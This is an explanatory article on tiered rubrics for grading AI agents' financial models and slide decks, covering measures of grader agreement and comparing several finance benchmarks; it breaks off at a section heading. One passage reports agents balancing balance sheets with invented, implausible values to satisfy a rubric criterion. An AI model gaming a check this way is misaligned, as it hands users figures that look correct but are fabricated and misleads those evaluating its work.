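# Tiered rubrics for professional work produced by language models, and how consistently graders apply them

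## Rubrics, graders and measures of agreement

A rubric is a written scoring scheme that lists what a grader should look at in a piece of work and how many points each part can earn. Teachers have long used rubrics for essays and lab reports, and researchers now also write them for the work of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model that uses tools, such as a code interpreter or a spreadsheet program, is called an agent. An agent can take the kind of request a manager would send and return finished files, such as a workbook, slide deck or memo, which are called deliverables. Much of the research concerns one kind of deliverable, the financial model, a spreadsheet that projects a business's accounts or estimates its value.

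Rubrics for financial models can have more than a hundred entries. A rubric's length doesn't show whether two people using it would give the same workbook the same score, so their agreement has to be measured.

### Why an answer key is not enough

An answer key can check part of a workbook by comparing its numbers with the expected ones, as unit tests do with the output of code. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 101 tasks that each required building a spreadsheet from scratch. One task called for a company's daily accounts over ten years and ended with 130 numerical questions. Only one agent answered all 130 correctly, and its workbook still failed the quality criteria. The agent had typed in the dates and the ten-year horizon as fixed values, and the formulas broke when key inputs changed substantially. Postponing the deal by a quarter would have meant rebuilding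 much of the workbook.

Clarity matters for the same reason. Poeltl and colleagues recall that an unclear spreadsheet led Barclays to buy 179 Lehman Brothers assets by mistake in 2008.

A deeper problem with answer keys is that many of the numbers have no single right value. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected workbooks that professional analysts had built independently for the same companies, and graded each against another as if the other were the key. They compared up to nine quantities per pair, and the median workbook matched its key on only a third of them. Pairs agreed on the risk-free interest rate, which anyone can look up, 66% of the time, but on the overall discount rate (the yearly rate that converts future cash into today's money) only 13% of the time. Looser tolerances do not solve this. At four times the standard width, a third of the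 pairs still matched on fewer than 70% of the quantities, and a key that accepts any share price within 40% tests very little.

A rubric avoids both problems by describing properties of good work instead of specifying one correct file. It can require the forecast to follow from stated assumptions without prescribing the assumptions themselves. But a grader has to decide whether the file fits the description, and that decision can vary.

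### The parts of a rubric

Suppose a task asks for a workbook that values a company for a buyout, a purchase that the buyer funds mostly with debt. A very small invented rubric might look like this:

| Item | Points | How the grader awards them |
|---|---|---|
| Debt schedule | 30, 20, 10 or 0 | 30: formulas drive every loan's balance and interest. 20: one loan has an error that a reviewer could fix in minutes. 10: balances appear, but interest does not depend on them. 0: no usable schedule. |
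| Balance sheet balances in every forecast year | 15 or 0 | Yes or no |
| Every table states its units | 5 or 0 | Yes or no |
| Gate: the forecast contains live formulas | none | If not, the total is 0 |

Each of the top three rows is an item, one thing that the rubric grades separately. The debt schedule has four tiers, each a described score level. The other two items are yes/no criteria, with no partial credit. An item's weight is its share of the total: 60% for the debt schedule, 30% for the balance check and 10% for the units. With $p_i$ for the points earned on item $i$ and $P_i$ for the points possible, the score out of 100 is

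$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i p_i}{\sum_i P_i}.$$

A workbook with one small loan error, a balance sheet that balances and no units earns 20 points for the debt schedule, 15 for the balance sheet and 0 for units. The total is 35 of 50 points, or 70%. A stricter grader who puts the debt schedule one tier lower gives the workbook 50%.

The gate is applied separately from this sum. If the agent pasted in plain numbers, the workbook scores zero regardless of the rest. Other gates cap the score. Lu and colleagues describe a workbook that passed 96% of its items even though its balance sheet did not balance in any of the five forecast years. Its items added up to a score of 60, but the gate capped it at 40. The rubrics in *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) combine a pass/fail gate with tiered items, each worth 50, 20, 10 or 5 points.

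Some rubrics also subtract points. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which scores long research reports, gives each criterion a weight between −5 and 5, with negative weights for errors. It multiplies each weight by 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how fully the criterion applies, and divides the sum by the total of the positive weights. Penalties can make the score negative, so *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, cuts scores off at 0 and 1.

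The grader can be a person, a fixed program (for the balance check, say) or a language model. A language model used as a grader is called a judge.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

A claim that a rubric gives reproducible scores can mean three things. It can mean that two graders who score the same workbook agree, which is grader agreement. It can mean that one grader who scores the same workbook again gives the same score, which is run-to-run consistency. Human graders can be inconsistent because their standards drift and they forget how they scored before. Language model judges vary because they normally choose their words with some randomness, so an identical request can produce a different verdict. The claim can also mean that an agent gets the same score when it attempts the task again and produces a different workbook.

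A judge can agree closely with itself across repeated runs but less closely with other judges. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports a Cohen's kappa (defined below; 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.983 between repeated runs of one judge but 0.746 between two different judges. A judge that misreads an item the same way every time is still perfectly consistent, so *Rating Roulette* (2025) measures a judge's reliability across its own runs separately from its agreement with other graders.

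Evidence on how scores vary when an agent repeats a task is scarcer, because running agents is expensive. Poeltl and colleagues spent over $57,000 on running agents but recorded only one attempt per agent and task. Lu and colleagues also recorded only one. A single attempt isn't enough to distinguish an agent that reliably earns 70 on a task from one whose scores range from 50 to 90.

Researchers can also easily mix the meanings up in one experiment. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a language model against one judge's scores and measured a gain of 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they generated new answers and had a different judge grade them, the gain was 0.023. Because both the answers and the judge had changed, the check does not isolate the judge's influence, as they point out.

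### Comparing verdicts item by item

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of LLM judges in medicine, lists nine statistics that researchers commonly report. They are not interchangeable, because some compare graders item by item and others compare total scores.

Percentage agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict, is the simplest measure. It depends heavily on whom the grader must agree with. The healthcare review cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

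It also ignores luck. Two graders who each tick "met" at random for half the criteria will agree on about half of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k a_k b_k.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the shares of items that the two graders put in category $k$. The chance agreement $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader assigned verdicts at random in those same proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative below that. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of two judges on research reports, 78.5% agreement gave a kappa of 0.53, which implies chance agreement of about 54%.

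Plain kappa treats 30 against 20 points as the same failure as 30 against 0. Weighted kappa, the usual choice for tiers, does not:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}.$$

The share of items that one grader puts in tier $i$ and the other in tier $j$ is $o_{ij}$, and the share expected by chance is $e_{ij} = a_i b_j$. The penalty $w_{ij}$ is the distance between the tiers, either $|i-j|$ or its square. With squared penalties, a three-tier disagreement is penalized nine times as much as a one-tier disagreement. The usual version measures distance in tiers rather than points, so on an item with tiers worth 50, 20, 10 and 5 points, a disagreement between the top two tiers (30 points) gets the same penalty as one between the bottom two (5 points).

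Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of graders and tolerates missing scores. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores for the same item and $D_e$ the average disagreement between scores drawn from the whole pool. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement: 0 or 1 for yes/no verdicts, typically the squared difference for numerical scores.

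The remaining item-level measures treat one grader, usually a human expert, as the reference. Call one verdict "positive" and count the true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). Then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad \text{FNR} = \frac{FN}{FN+TP}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Macro F1 is the plain average of $F_1$ with "met" as the positive verdict and $F_1$ with "not met" as the positive verdict, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. For yes/no verdicts, macro F1 is the same whichever grader is the reference, as *LiveMedBench* (2026) notes. Averaging methods can also differ. *DRBench Pro* (2026), for example, computes macro F1 for each report separately and then takes the mean.

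Studies of LLM judges do not all define false positives and false negatives the same way. Poeltl and colleagues count a violation as a positive, so a false positive is a fault that the judge wrongly reports. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts a satisfied criterion as a positive, so the same mistake is a false negative.

Small error rates also add up over a long rubric. Poeltl and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 1.82% against experts, and their judge grades 109 criteria. If its errors are independent and all 109 criteria apply, a flawless workbook has only about a 13% chance of receiving no false complaints ($0.9818^{109}$). Their pass rule therefore allows a few violations, which by their calculation raises a perfect workbook's chance of passing to 94.6%.

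### High agreement with a low kappa

Suppose two graders each check 100 yes/no criteria on two workbooks, one strong and one mediocre. On the strong workbook, both graders mark 95 criteria as met and one as not met, and they disagree on the other four, two in each direction. On the mediocre workbook, both mark 48 as met and 48 as not met, and they again disagree on four, two in each direction. Agreement is 96% on both workbooks. The table uses the first grader as the reference and counts a criterion marked as not met as a positive.

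| Measure | Strong workbook | Mediocre workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Macro F1 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 4% |
| False negative rate | 67% | 4% |

On the strong workbook, each grader marks 97% of criteria as met, so chance agreement is $0.97^2 + 0.03^2 = 0.942$. The graders' observed agreement is 0.960, which is 0.018 above chance out of a possible 0.058, so kappa is about 0.31. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. Kappa is low here because the graders flagged five criteria between them as unmet and agreed on only one of the five.

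Real cases can be more extreme. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked 100 edited texts; one answered yes every time and the other 98 times. They agreed on 98% of the texts, but chance agreement was also 98%, so kappa was 0.00. In Peng and colleagues' data, two groups of annotators agreed on only 90.4% of criteria, but kappa was 0.808 because chance agreement was close to 50%.

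Financial workbooks probably resemble the strong workbook more than the mediocre one. One leading agent in Poeltl and colleagues' tests averaged between 87 and 90 out of 100, so its files met most criteria. Researchers handle the problem differently. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha. *LiveMedBench* replaces kappa with Gwet's AC1, which has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. On the strong workbook above, AC1 would be 0.96 even though the two graders disagree about most of the faults. The false negative rate is more useful for rubrics that nearly every file mostly satisfies.

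### Comparing total scores

Pearson correlation measures how closely two graders' total scores, $x_i$ and $y_i$ for deliverable $i$, follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

Kendall's tau uses only the order. Among all pairs of deliverables (or of agents), let $C$ be the number that both graders put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders:

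$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

When Lu and colleagues removed the gates from their scoring, 11 of the 276 pairs among their 24 agents changed order. If there were no ties, Kendall's tau between the two rankings is (265 − 11)/276 = 0.92. Tiers produce many tied scores, and a variant called tau-b adjusts the denominator for them.

Neither statistic depends on the level of the scores. Suppose two graders score five deliverables, and Grader B is always 15 points more generous:

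| Deliverable | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 |
| 2 | 55 | 70 |
| 3 | 60 | 75 |
| 4 | 70 | 85 |
| 5 | 80 | 95 |

Grader B scores every deliverable higher than Grader A by the same number of points, so $r = 1$. Both graders put all ten pairs of deliverables in the same order, so $\tau = 1$. They never give a deliverable the same score, so percentage agreement is zero. Krippendorff's alpha with squared differences is below 1, at 0.58, because it compares the scores themselves. If a firm accepts work that scores 70 or more, Grader A passes two deliverables and Grader B passes four.

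Leniency is a grader's tendency to score everything higher than other graders do. Judges show milder forms of it. Poeltl and colleagues had two judges grade the same 303 attempts, and the totals correlated at 0.901, but one judge scored 1.91 points lower on average. Rao and Callison-Burch found a judge that overrated chatbot conversations by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the reference scores. A constant offset doesn't change a ranking if one judge grades every agent. It does affect pass marks and comparisons of scores from different judges, so in those cases studies should report the average difference between graders alongside the correlation.

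## How a tiered rubric for a financial model and its slide deck is built

Krumdick and colleagues published the rubrics of *FrontierFinance* in full, so readers can count the decisions a grader has to make. The benchmark came out in April 2026 and has 25 tasks, in each of which an agent must build a financial model of a real company from its public filings. Finance professionals wrote the tasks and rubrics. A separate benchmark of the same name, from August 2026, grades long written answers to investment research questions.

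### Five types of financial model, one rubric each

The tasks cover five types of financial model, with five companies or deals for each.

| Type | What the workbook does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Three-statement | Links the income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement and forecasts all three | Merck |
| Buyout (LBO, for leveraged buyout) | Projects cash flow, debt repayment and the buyer's return | Electronic Arts |
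| Discounted cash flow | Values a business by converting its forecast cash flows into today's money | AutoZone |
| Merger | Combines two companies and tests whether the buyer's earnings per share rise or fall | Cisco and Splunk |
| Lender | Tests whether a borrower can repay its debts, including in bad years | Carnival |

All five tasks of a type share one rubric, which has 5 to 11 categories depending on the type. Poeltl and colleagues decided against a rubric for each task because the writers would have to restate the basics of good spreadsheet work every time and could not realistically validate each criterion. One rubric per type is a compromise that can still cover the specific mechanics of a buyout or a merger but requires the experts to write only five rubrics.

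Finance professionals with two to five years of experience also did ten of the tasks themselves, two of each type. They took 18.3 hours per task on average, with a range of 6.5 to 35 hours. A finance professional who helped design the rubrics had expected 8 to 16 hours, with an average of 12.5. The lender workbooks took only about 6.5 to 7.5 hours, partly because the buyout workbooks came first and used similar logic. Lu and colleagues, citing the benchmark, give 8 to 10 hours for a discounted cash flow workbook and 13 to 16 for a three-statement one. Those figures span the same range as the advance estimates, so they are probably estimates too.

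The rubrics set points by how much effort a person would need to repair a mistake, so an error that forces substantial rework loses far more points than one a reviewer can fix quickly. Presumably this is because a firm has to correct an agent's workbook before a client sees it, which makes the hours of correction a fair measure of how serious the mistake is.

Krumdick and colleagues gave the rubric to both the agents and the human participants along with the task, whereas Poeltl and colleagues keep theirs from the agents. Disclosure is fairer in that nobody loses points for breaking a convention they had no way of knowing. But it also lets an agent aim for the literal wording of the criteria. Krumdick and colleagues found that agents had balanced some balance sheets with implausible, invented values just to satisfy the balancing criterion, although the task instructions alone might have prompted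 that. They also say the tasks took people longer than expected partly because following someone else's rubric took them away from their usual way of working.

The public release includes the rubrics but no automatic scorer. Anyone applying them has to set up a judge or hire graders, and the results depend on that choice.

### The buyout rubric from the gate to the slides

In the published buyout task, the agent plays a vice president at a private equity firm considering buying Electronic Arts, the video game company, for $210 a share. The agent must deliver a one-sheet workbook and an investment memo written as a slide deck.

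The instructions fix many of the inputs. There are 260.0 million shares, so the equity value (the total price of all the shares) has one right answer, $54.6 billion. The buyer borrows $12 billion through a first-lien loan, whose lenders have the first claim on the company's assets, and $6 billion through second-lien debt, which ranks behind it. The agent uses its judgment to forecast revenue and costs, but has to document a reason for every assumption.

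Grading starts with a gate, which the workbook passes only if the agent used the correct types of filing, identified the end of the fiscal year correctly, and did not mix periods or accounting bases. If it fails, the total score is zero. The fiscal year is easy to get wrong for Electronic Arts because it ends in March, so fiscal 2026 covers mostly 2025.

The gate overlaps with a later item on the step from equity value to enterprise value, which is the value of the whole business including its debt and minus its cash. A workbook that takes major components of this calculation from the fiscal 2025 balance sheet instead of the 2026 one earns 5 of 30 points. But a strict grader could treat the same mistake as a wrong fiscal period and fail the workbook at the gate, so that it loses all its points instead of 25. Lu and colleagues limit this risk by using code to decide every gate, and their gates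 only cap the score.

Once a workbook is through the gate, the grader scores eight categories:

| Category | Items | Points | Share | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval and fidelity | 2 | 100 | 10.6% | Permitted sources; historical figures that match the filings |
| Transaction structure and valuation | 5 | 120 | 12.8% | Purchase price, enterprise value, valuation multiples, deal inputs, loan terms |
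| Sources and uses | 2 | 50 | 5.3% | Where the purchase money comes from and what it pays for |
| Financial forecast and cash flow | 8 | 200 | 21.3% | Revenue, costs, earnings, cash flow and the assumptions behind them |
| Debt schedule and mechanics | 5 | 125 | 13.3% | Loan balances, repayments, the credit line, interest |
| Returns and sensitivity | 4 | 80 | 8.5% | The buyer's return, and how it changes with the purchase and sale prices |
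| Workbook engineering and reviewability | 4 | 85 | 9.0% | Color coding, built-in checks, traceable calculations |
| Investment memo | 7 | 180 | 19.1% | The slide deck's content and presentation |
| Total | 37 | 940 | 100% | |

The slide deck accounts for almost a fifth of the points. One of the 37 items is a yes/no check that the sources of funds equal the uses of funds, which earns either 20 points or none. Ten items have three levels, 23 have four and three have five.

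These add up to 139 described levels, and the gate's pass and fail rows bring the total to 141. Krumdick and colleagues report up to 140 criteria per rubric in the paper and up to 141 on the dataset's page. They therefore seem to count each row of the rubric, meaning each tier description, as a criterion, and a grader of a buyout makes 38 decisions. Poeltl and colleagues' 109 criteria each require a separate verdict, so their rubric involves almost three times as many judgments despite having fewer listed criteria. The five *FrontierFinance* rubrics have 491 criteria in total, which comes to roughly 130 separate judgments if the other four have similar proportions.

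All five companies share one rubric, but some of its examples come from the video game business, such as growth in "live services" in the item on management guidance and franchise fatigue in the item on risks. The other four buyout targets are Walgreens, two software companies (Dayforce and Smartsheet) and Rover, an online marketplace for pet care. A grader of the Walgreens deck has to work out the equivalents for a pharmacy chain.

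An item on mandatory repayments, worth 20 points, has the opposite problem. The Electronic Arts instructions don't specify any repayments. For that case the top tier requires only correct repayment logic, so the grader has to decide whether a workbook with no repayment line qualifies.

### Three items, tier by tier

Three items show how the tier descriptions work. The first covers figures a grader can look up. The second covers the cash sweep, the rule that the company uses its spare cash to repay debt. The third covers the quality of the writing and analysis in the slides.

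| Item | Points | Description, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical accuracy | 50 | Every historical value matches the filings exactly, with no rounding or sign errors, and its source is clear |
| | 40 | Immaterial discrepancies, such as rounding or signs, in minor lines only |
| | 20 | A material error or missing value in a minor line, or several small discrepancies that reduce confidence |
| | 10 | A material error or missing value in a core line such as revenue or net income, or widespread inaccuracies |
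| | 0 | Systematic problems, such as consistent rounding or partial estimation, that call for substantial re-extraction |
| Cash sweep | 30 | Cash flow covers any mandatory repayment, the company keeps its minimum cash, and the rest repays the first-lien loan in full and then the second-lien debt |
| | 20 | The sweep works, but the order of repayment is slightly off or the minimum-cash check has a minor error |
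| | 10 | A sweep exists but ignores the order of the loans, or does not enforce the minimum cash correctly |
| | 0 | No sweep, balances that someone adjusts by hand, or broken logic |
| Company overview in the slides | 40 | Thorough analysis of the business, its main products, named competitors and management, with data from filings and research |
| | 20 | Solid but surface-level; little or nothing on management |
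| | 5 | Could describe any company in the industry; no data from filings |
| | 0 | Missing, or materially incorrect about the company |

The accuracy item scores errors by how much work they take to repair. A workbook with rounded figures throughout scores lower than one with a single wrong revenue figure, even though the wrong revenue figure usually does more damage to a valuation. Someone can correct one revenue cell in a minute, but undoing the rounding means going back to the filings for every number.

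The tier descriptions also overlap here. Suppose an agent has rounded every historical figure to the nearest ten million dollars. One grader might call the discrepancies immaterial and award 40 points, while another might award none because the lowest tier explicitly names consistent rounding. The limit to minor lines counts against the first reading, but a grader who thinks the differences are trivial may give it little weight. The 40-point gap is 4.3% of the total, even though the item seems to require only a comparison of numbers.

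The cash sweep has a similar problem. A workbook that splits spare cash between the two loans in proportion to their size repays some second-lien debt before the first-lien loan is paid off. The 20-point tier lists that early repayment as an example of a slightly wrong order, but the 10-point tier lists proportional repayment as an example of ignoring the order altogether. The 10-point example is more specific, so a careful grader would probably choose that tier. The two tiers are harder to tell apart on minimum cash, where the grader has to choose between a "minor error" and a failure to enforce the minimum correctly.

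The tiers for the company overview are defined mostly by adjectives. A grader has to distinguish a thorough analysis from a solid one, a difference of 20 points. No tier fits an overview that is excellent on the business and its competitors but doesn't mention management, because the second tier combines missing management with a surface-level treatment of everything else. A deck that is thorough but gets one important fact about the company wrong can meet both the top and bottom descriptions.

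Overlaps like these do not necessarily make graders' total scores differ much. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, the annotators' total scores correlated at 0.986, although correlation does not measure differences in leniency.

### Uneven steps between tiers

The step from one tier to the next is worth between 5 and 30 points. The 37 items have 102 steps in all, averaging 9.2 points each, or about 1% of the total score. Every step on the cash sweep is worth 10 points. The steps on the company overview are worth 20, 15 and 5 points from the top tier down, so a disagreement about whether an overview is thorough changes the score four times as much as one about whether a generic overview deserves any points.

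The largest step is in the item on permitted sources. It gives 50 points if every reference clearly identifies its source and period, and 20 if a single reference has an imprecise label but the intended source is clear. The work therefore loses 30 points for one imprecise label, as much as it would for leaving out the cash sweep. Building a sweep takes far longer than the minute needed to fix a label, so this step seems to conflict with the repair principle. The experts may have wanted to be especially strict about sources because language models are known to invent data, but the 30 points are lost here even though no data is invented.

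Most of the points a fairly good deliverable loses come from dropping from the top tier to the second. A deliverable in the second tier on every item would lose 455 of the 940 points and score 51.6%, even though many second-tier descriptions are for work that is mostly correct with one minor error. A score of 52% therefore does not necessarily mean that half the work is wrong.

Steps of this kind also make scores hard to compare across types of financial model. Scores of 80% on the buyout rubric and 80% on the merger rubric are based on different sets of steps, so they are not necessarily equivalent.

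### A disputed convention

Some items reward conventions on which professionals disagree, and the clearest case is the treatment of interest. Macabacus, which publishes financial modeling tutorials, explains that interest in a buyout workbook reduces income, which reduces the cash available to repay debt, which raises the debt on which the company pays interest. A formula that depends on its own result in this way is a circular reference. Excel can handle it by iterative calculation, recalculating until the numbers settle. The rubric gives 20 points for a toggle, a cell that switches the loop on when it contains 1 and sets interest to zero when it contains 0.

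Macabacus says good buyout workbooks necessarily contain circular references. O'Reilly's *Debt Schedule and Circular References* also calls them crucial, because they help find the most debt a company can raise while still affording the interest. The *Financial Modelling Code* (2024) from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, instead recommends turning iterative calculation off, because an intentional loop disables the warnings that would reveal an accidental one. It advises users to solve the loop with algebra or avoid it by simplifying.

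The algebra is short for a single loan. Let $B_0$ and $B_1$ be the balance at the start and end of the year, $r$ the interest rate, $t$ the tax rate and $C$ the cash available for repayment before interest. Interest $I$ on the average balance is

$$I = r\,\frac{B_0+B_1}{2}, \qquad B_1 = B_0 - \bigl(C-(1-t)\,I\bigr).$$

The factor $(1-t)$ is there because interest reduces the tax bill. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

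$$I = \frac{r\,(2B_0-C)}{2-r\,(1-t)}.$$

The first-lien loan in the Electronic Arts task has an opening balance of $12,000 million and a rate of 8.2%, and the tax rate is 25%. If $C$ is $2,000 million, the algebra gives interest of about $931 million, the same as iteration would. The simplified method, which charges interest only on the opening balance, gives $984 million, about 6% more. The algebra becomes much messier with several loans, a credit line and a minimum cash balance, which may be why many bankers prefer iteration.

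A workbook that followed a professional body's advice would lose points under this rubric. If it solved the loop exactly but had no toggle, it would lose all 20 points for the toggle and probably 15 of the 30 for linking interest to the debt schedule, or 3.7% of the total. If it used opening balances instead, it would lose those same points and probably another 20 for the accuracy of the interest calculation, or 5.9% in all.

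The task instructions ask for a toggle, so an agent that omits it has disobeyed them. There is also a good argument for settling such questions in advance. ICAEW says that no set of modeling principles is universally accepted, and that its code is not meant for tick-box compliance. If a rubric left the choice open, each grader would apply a personal preference. Poeltl and colleagues fix house standards for this reason, so that a criterion such as a consistent sign convention has one correct answer. This makes scores easier to reproduce, but part of the score then measures adherence to the convention rather than the quality of the analysis.

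### Scoring an invented workbook

Suppose an agent submits a buyout workbook that deserves full marks except for its interest line, missing toggle and memo. The debt schedule calculates interest correctly, but the agent has pasted the results into the forecast as plain numbers to avoid the loop. This is hardcoding, the use of fixed values where there should be a formula, so the forecast stays the same if someone raises the interest rate.

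The slide deck describes the company in little depth, presents only one scenario for the buyer's return, lists generic risks and makes no clear recommendation.

Two graders score the deliverable. They agree on everything except three items, on which Grader B is one tier stricter.

| Item | Maximum | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest linked to the debt schedule | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Circularity toggle | 20 | 0 | 0 |
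| **Calculation of free cash flow** | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| **Transparency of calculations** | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Memo: summary and recommendation | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| **Memo: company overview** | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Memo: industry | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Memo: deal terms | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Memo: returns | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Memo: risks | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Memo: presentation | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| The other 26 items | 650 | 650 | 650 |
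| Total | 940 | 765 | 730 |
| Score | 100% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Three one-tier disagreements lower the score by 35 points, or 3.7% of the total. The effect depends heavily on which items graders disagree about. Three disagreements over 5-point steps would change the score by 1.6%, while three over steps of 30, 25 and 20 points would change it by 8.0%.

Grader A's total also combines very different scores for the two files. The workbook earns 695 of its 760 points (91.4%), and the memo earns 70 of 180 (38.9%). The memo loses 110 points for being thin, while the workbook loses 65 for the interest line and toggle together. The larger deduction for the memo fits the repair principle, since an analyst could relink the interest row and add a toggle fairly quickly but would need hours to research and write a proper memo. This weighting is less helpful to someone who opens the workbook to test a higher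 interest rate and gets the wrong return.

The pasted interest line affects more than the one item written for it. It accounts for the missing toggle, and it breaks the top-tier requirements that every part of the cash flow calculation use formulas and that the workbook contain no hidden fixed values. It also breaks two requirements that both graders overlooked, if those are read literally. One is that a change to any forecast assumption flow through the whole workbook, and the other is that the displayed returns update whenever an assumption changes. The six items are worth 155 points, or 16.5% of the total, so the points lost to this one mistake depend on how many times the grader counts it. A grader who considers it serious is likely to be strict on several of the six at once, so differences between graders would add up instead of canceling out.

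## Other ways to score spreadsheets, decks and reports

A grader using the buyout rubric chooses among three to five described levels for nearly every item, while most other benchmarks of professional work use yes-or-no questions. These make each decision simpler, but the grader can't mark a fault as minor or serious. The designers of a yes-or-no rubric have to account for severity through the weights, or through the rule that decides whether the work passes.

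### One list for every task

MBABench-2.0, which Poeltl and colleagues published in October 2026, uses one list of 129 yes/no criteria for all its tasks, from company valuations to personal finance calculators. Of these, 93 apply to every workbook and the other 36 are conditional. For example, a criterion about a switch for circular references applies only if the financial model needs such a reference. Each task's author decides which conditional criteria apply before grading starts, and the total for a workbook is between 105 and 126. Code checks 20 of the 129 criteria, and a judge decides the rest.

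Agents see only the house standards, a short file written like a firm's internal guidelines, so they can follow the conventions without knowing which ones earn points.

A workbook meets a criterion only if the grader finds no mistake, so one number typed into a formula costs as much as a hundred. To reflect how serious a violation is, finance experts sorted the criteria into four importance levels with base weights of 12, 5, 2 and 1. They also sorted them into 12 categories, each with a fixed share of the score. The weight of criterion $i$ in category $c$ is

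$$w_i = W_c \times \frac{b_i d_i}{\sum_{j \in A_c} b_j d_j}.$$

Here $W_c$ is the category's share, $b_i$ is the base weight, and $A_c$ is the set of criteria in the category that apply to the task. The factor $d_i$ is 1 for most criteria, but 0.35 for nine that an agent can largely meet by keeping what the input workbook already contains.

The assumptions category, for instance, has seven criteria and makes up 7% of the score. One criterion requires a single date cell that drives the whole timeline. Its base weight is 5 and the category's discounted weights total 11.9, so the criterion makes up 5/11.9 of the 7%, or 2.94% of the score. If a conditional criterion with a weight of 1 does not apply, the total falls to 10.9 and the date criterion's share rises to 3.21%.

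Fixed shares stop a long list of small checks from dominating the score. The 36 formatting criteria together count for 9.5% of the score, while the three accuracy criteria count for 19%. The accuracy of the final calculations alone counts for 10.36%.

### A rubric for every task

By contrast, *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its 100 investment banking tasks its own rubric, with 150 yes/no criteria on average. The tasks call for workbooks, slide decks and memos. A critical criterion is worth 10 points, a major one 5, a minor one 3 and a "nice to have" 1. The score is the percentage of available points that the deliverable earns. Because each rubric applies to only one task, its criteria can specify exact results. For example, one criterion requires earnings per share of $2.70, $3.74 and $4.74 in three successive years, each within five cents.

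Writing these rubrics was difficult. Bankers first graded sample deliverables without set criteria, and different bankers found very different flaws in the same file. Committees then struggled to agree on criteria, and rubrics for similar tasks varied haphazardly. Lau and colleagues eventually gave the writers draft criteria from a language model, target weights for six categories (with the most weight on technical correctness) and templates for each type of task, in which a banker only filled in key values. The finished rubrics are separate documents, but those for the same type of task probably have a lot in common, so the design is closer to the single rubric per type in *FrontierFinance* than it first appears.

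Rubrics for single tasks can also be short. In *The AI Productivity Index*, Benchek, Vidgen and colleagues (2025) grade text answers to tasks from banking, consulting, law and medicine. Their benchmark, APEX-v1-extended, has about 15 equally weighted criteria per task, and the score is the percentage met. In one example, an agent calculates investors' returns from buying a European distributor of heating and cooling supplies, under two scenarios for its later sale. Each of the ten criteria is a number, and answers within about 1% of it are accepted.

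Such narrow ranges are fair only because the request specifies the conventions, down to the order in which the investors get paid. The ten numbers also depend on one another, so an agent that overlooks the instruction to assume payroll growth of 7% a year instead of 5% could miss all ten criteria.

Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) limits this effect by checking formulas separately from values. A formula that points to the right cells passes even if one of those cells contains a wrong number. In workbooks built from scratch, the leading agent passed 89% of the formula checks but 64% of the numerical ones.

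### Shared or task-specific criteria

The main argument for a shared list is that researchers can test a judge on each criterion separately. BankerToolBench has about 15,000 criteria, each for a single task, and Poeltl and colleagues point out that its developers validated their judge only in aggregate. A shared list is also easy to extend to a new task, which requires only 36 decisions about which conditional criteria apply. Because the category shares never change, scores on different tasks are on roughly the same scale.

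The argument for separate rubrics is that general criteria miss too much. The bankers who advised Lau and colleagues complained that unusable work could score highly on earlier benchmarks because their rubrics were incomplete. Lau and colleagues' own rubrics grew past 100 criteria because reviewers kept finding important flaws that shorter versions did not cover.

A shared list can't include the right share price for a particular company, either. MBABench-2.0 provides an answer key for each task, but the whole key counts toward only one criterion, the one on final calculations. On the task with 130 questions, a workbook with 129 correct answers loses the same 10.36% as a workbook with none. BankerToolBench can spread the key figures over many criteria and give credit for each. The shared list is therefore better for judging how well an agent built the workbook, while the separate rubrics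 are better for judging how much of the analysis is right.

### Subtracting points for errors

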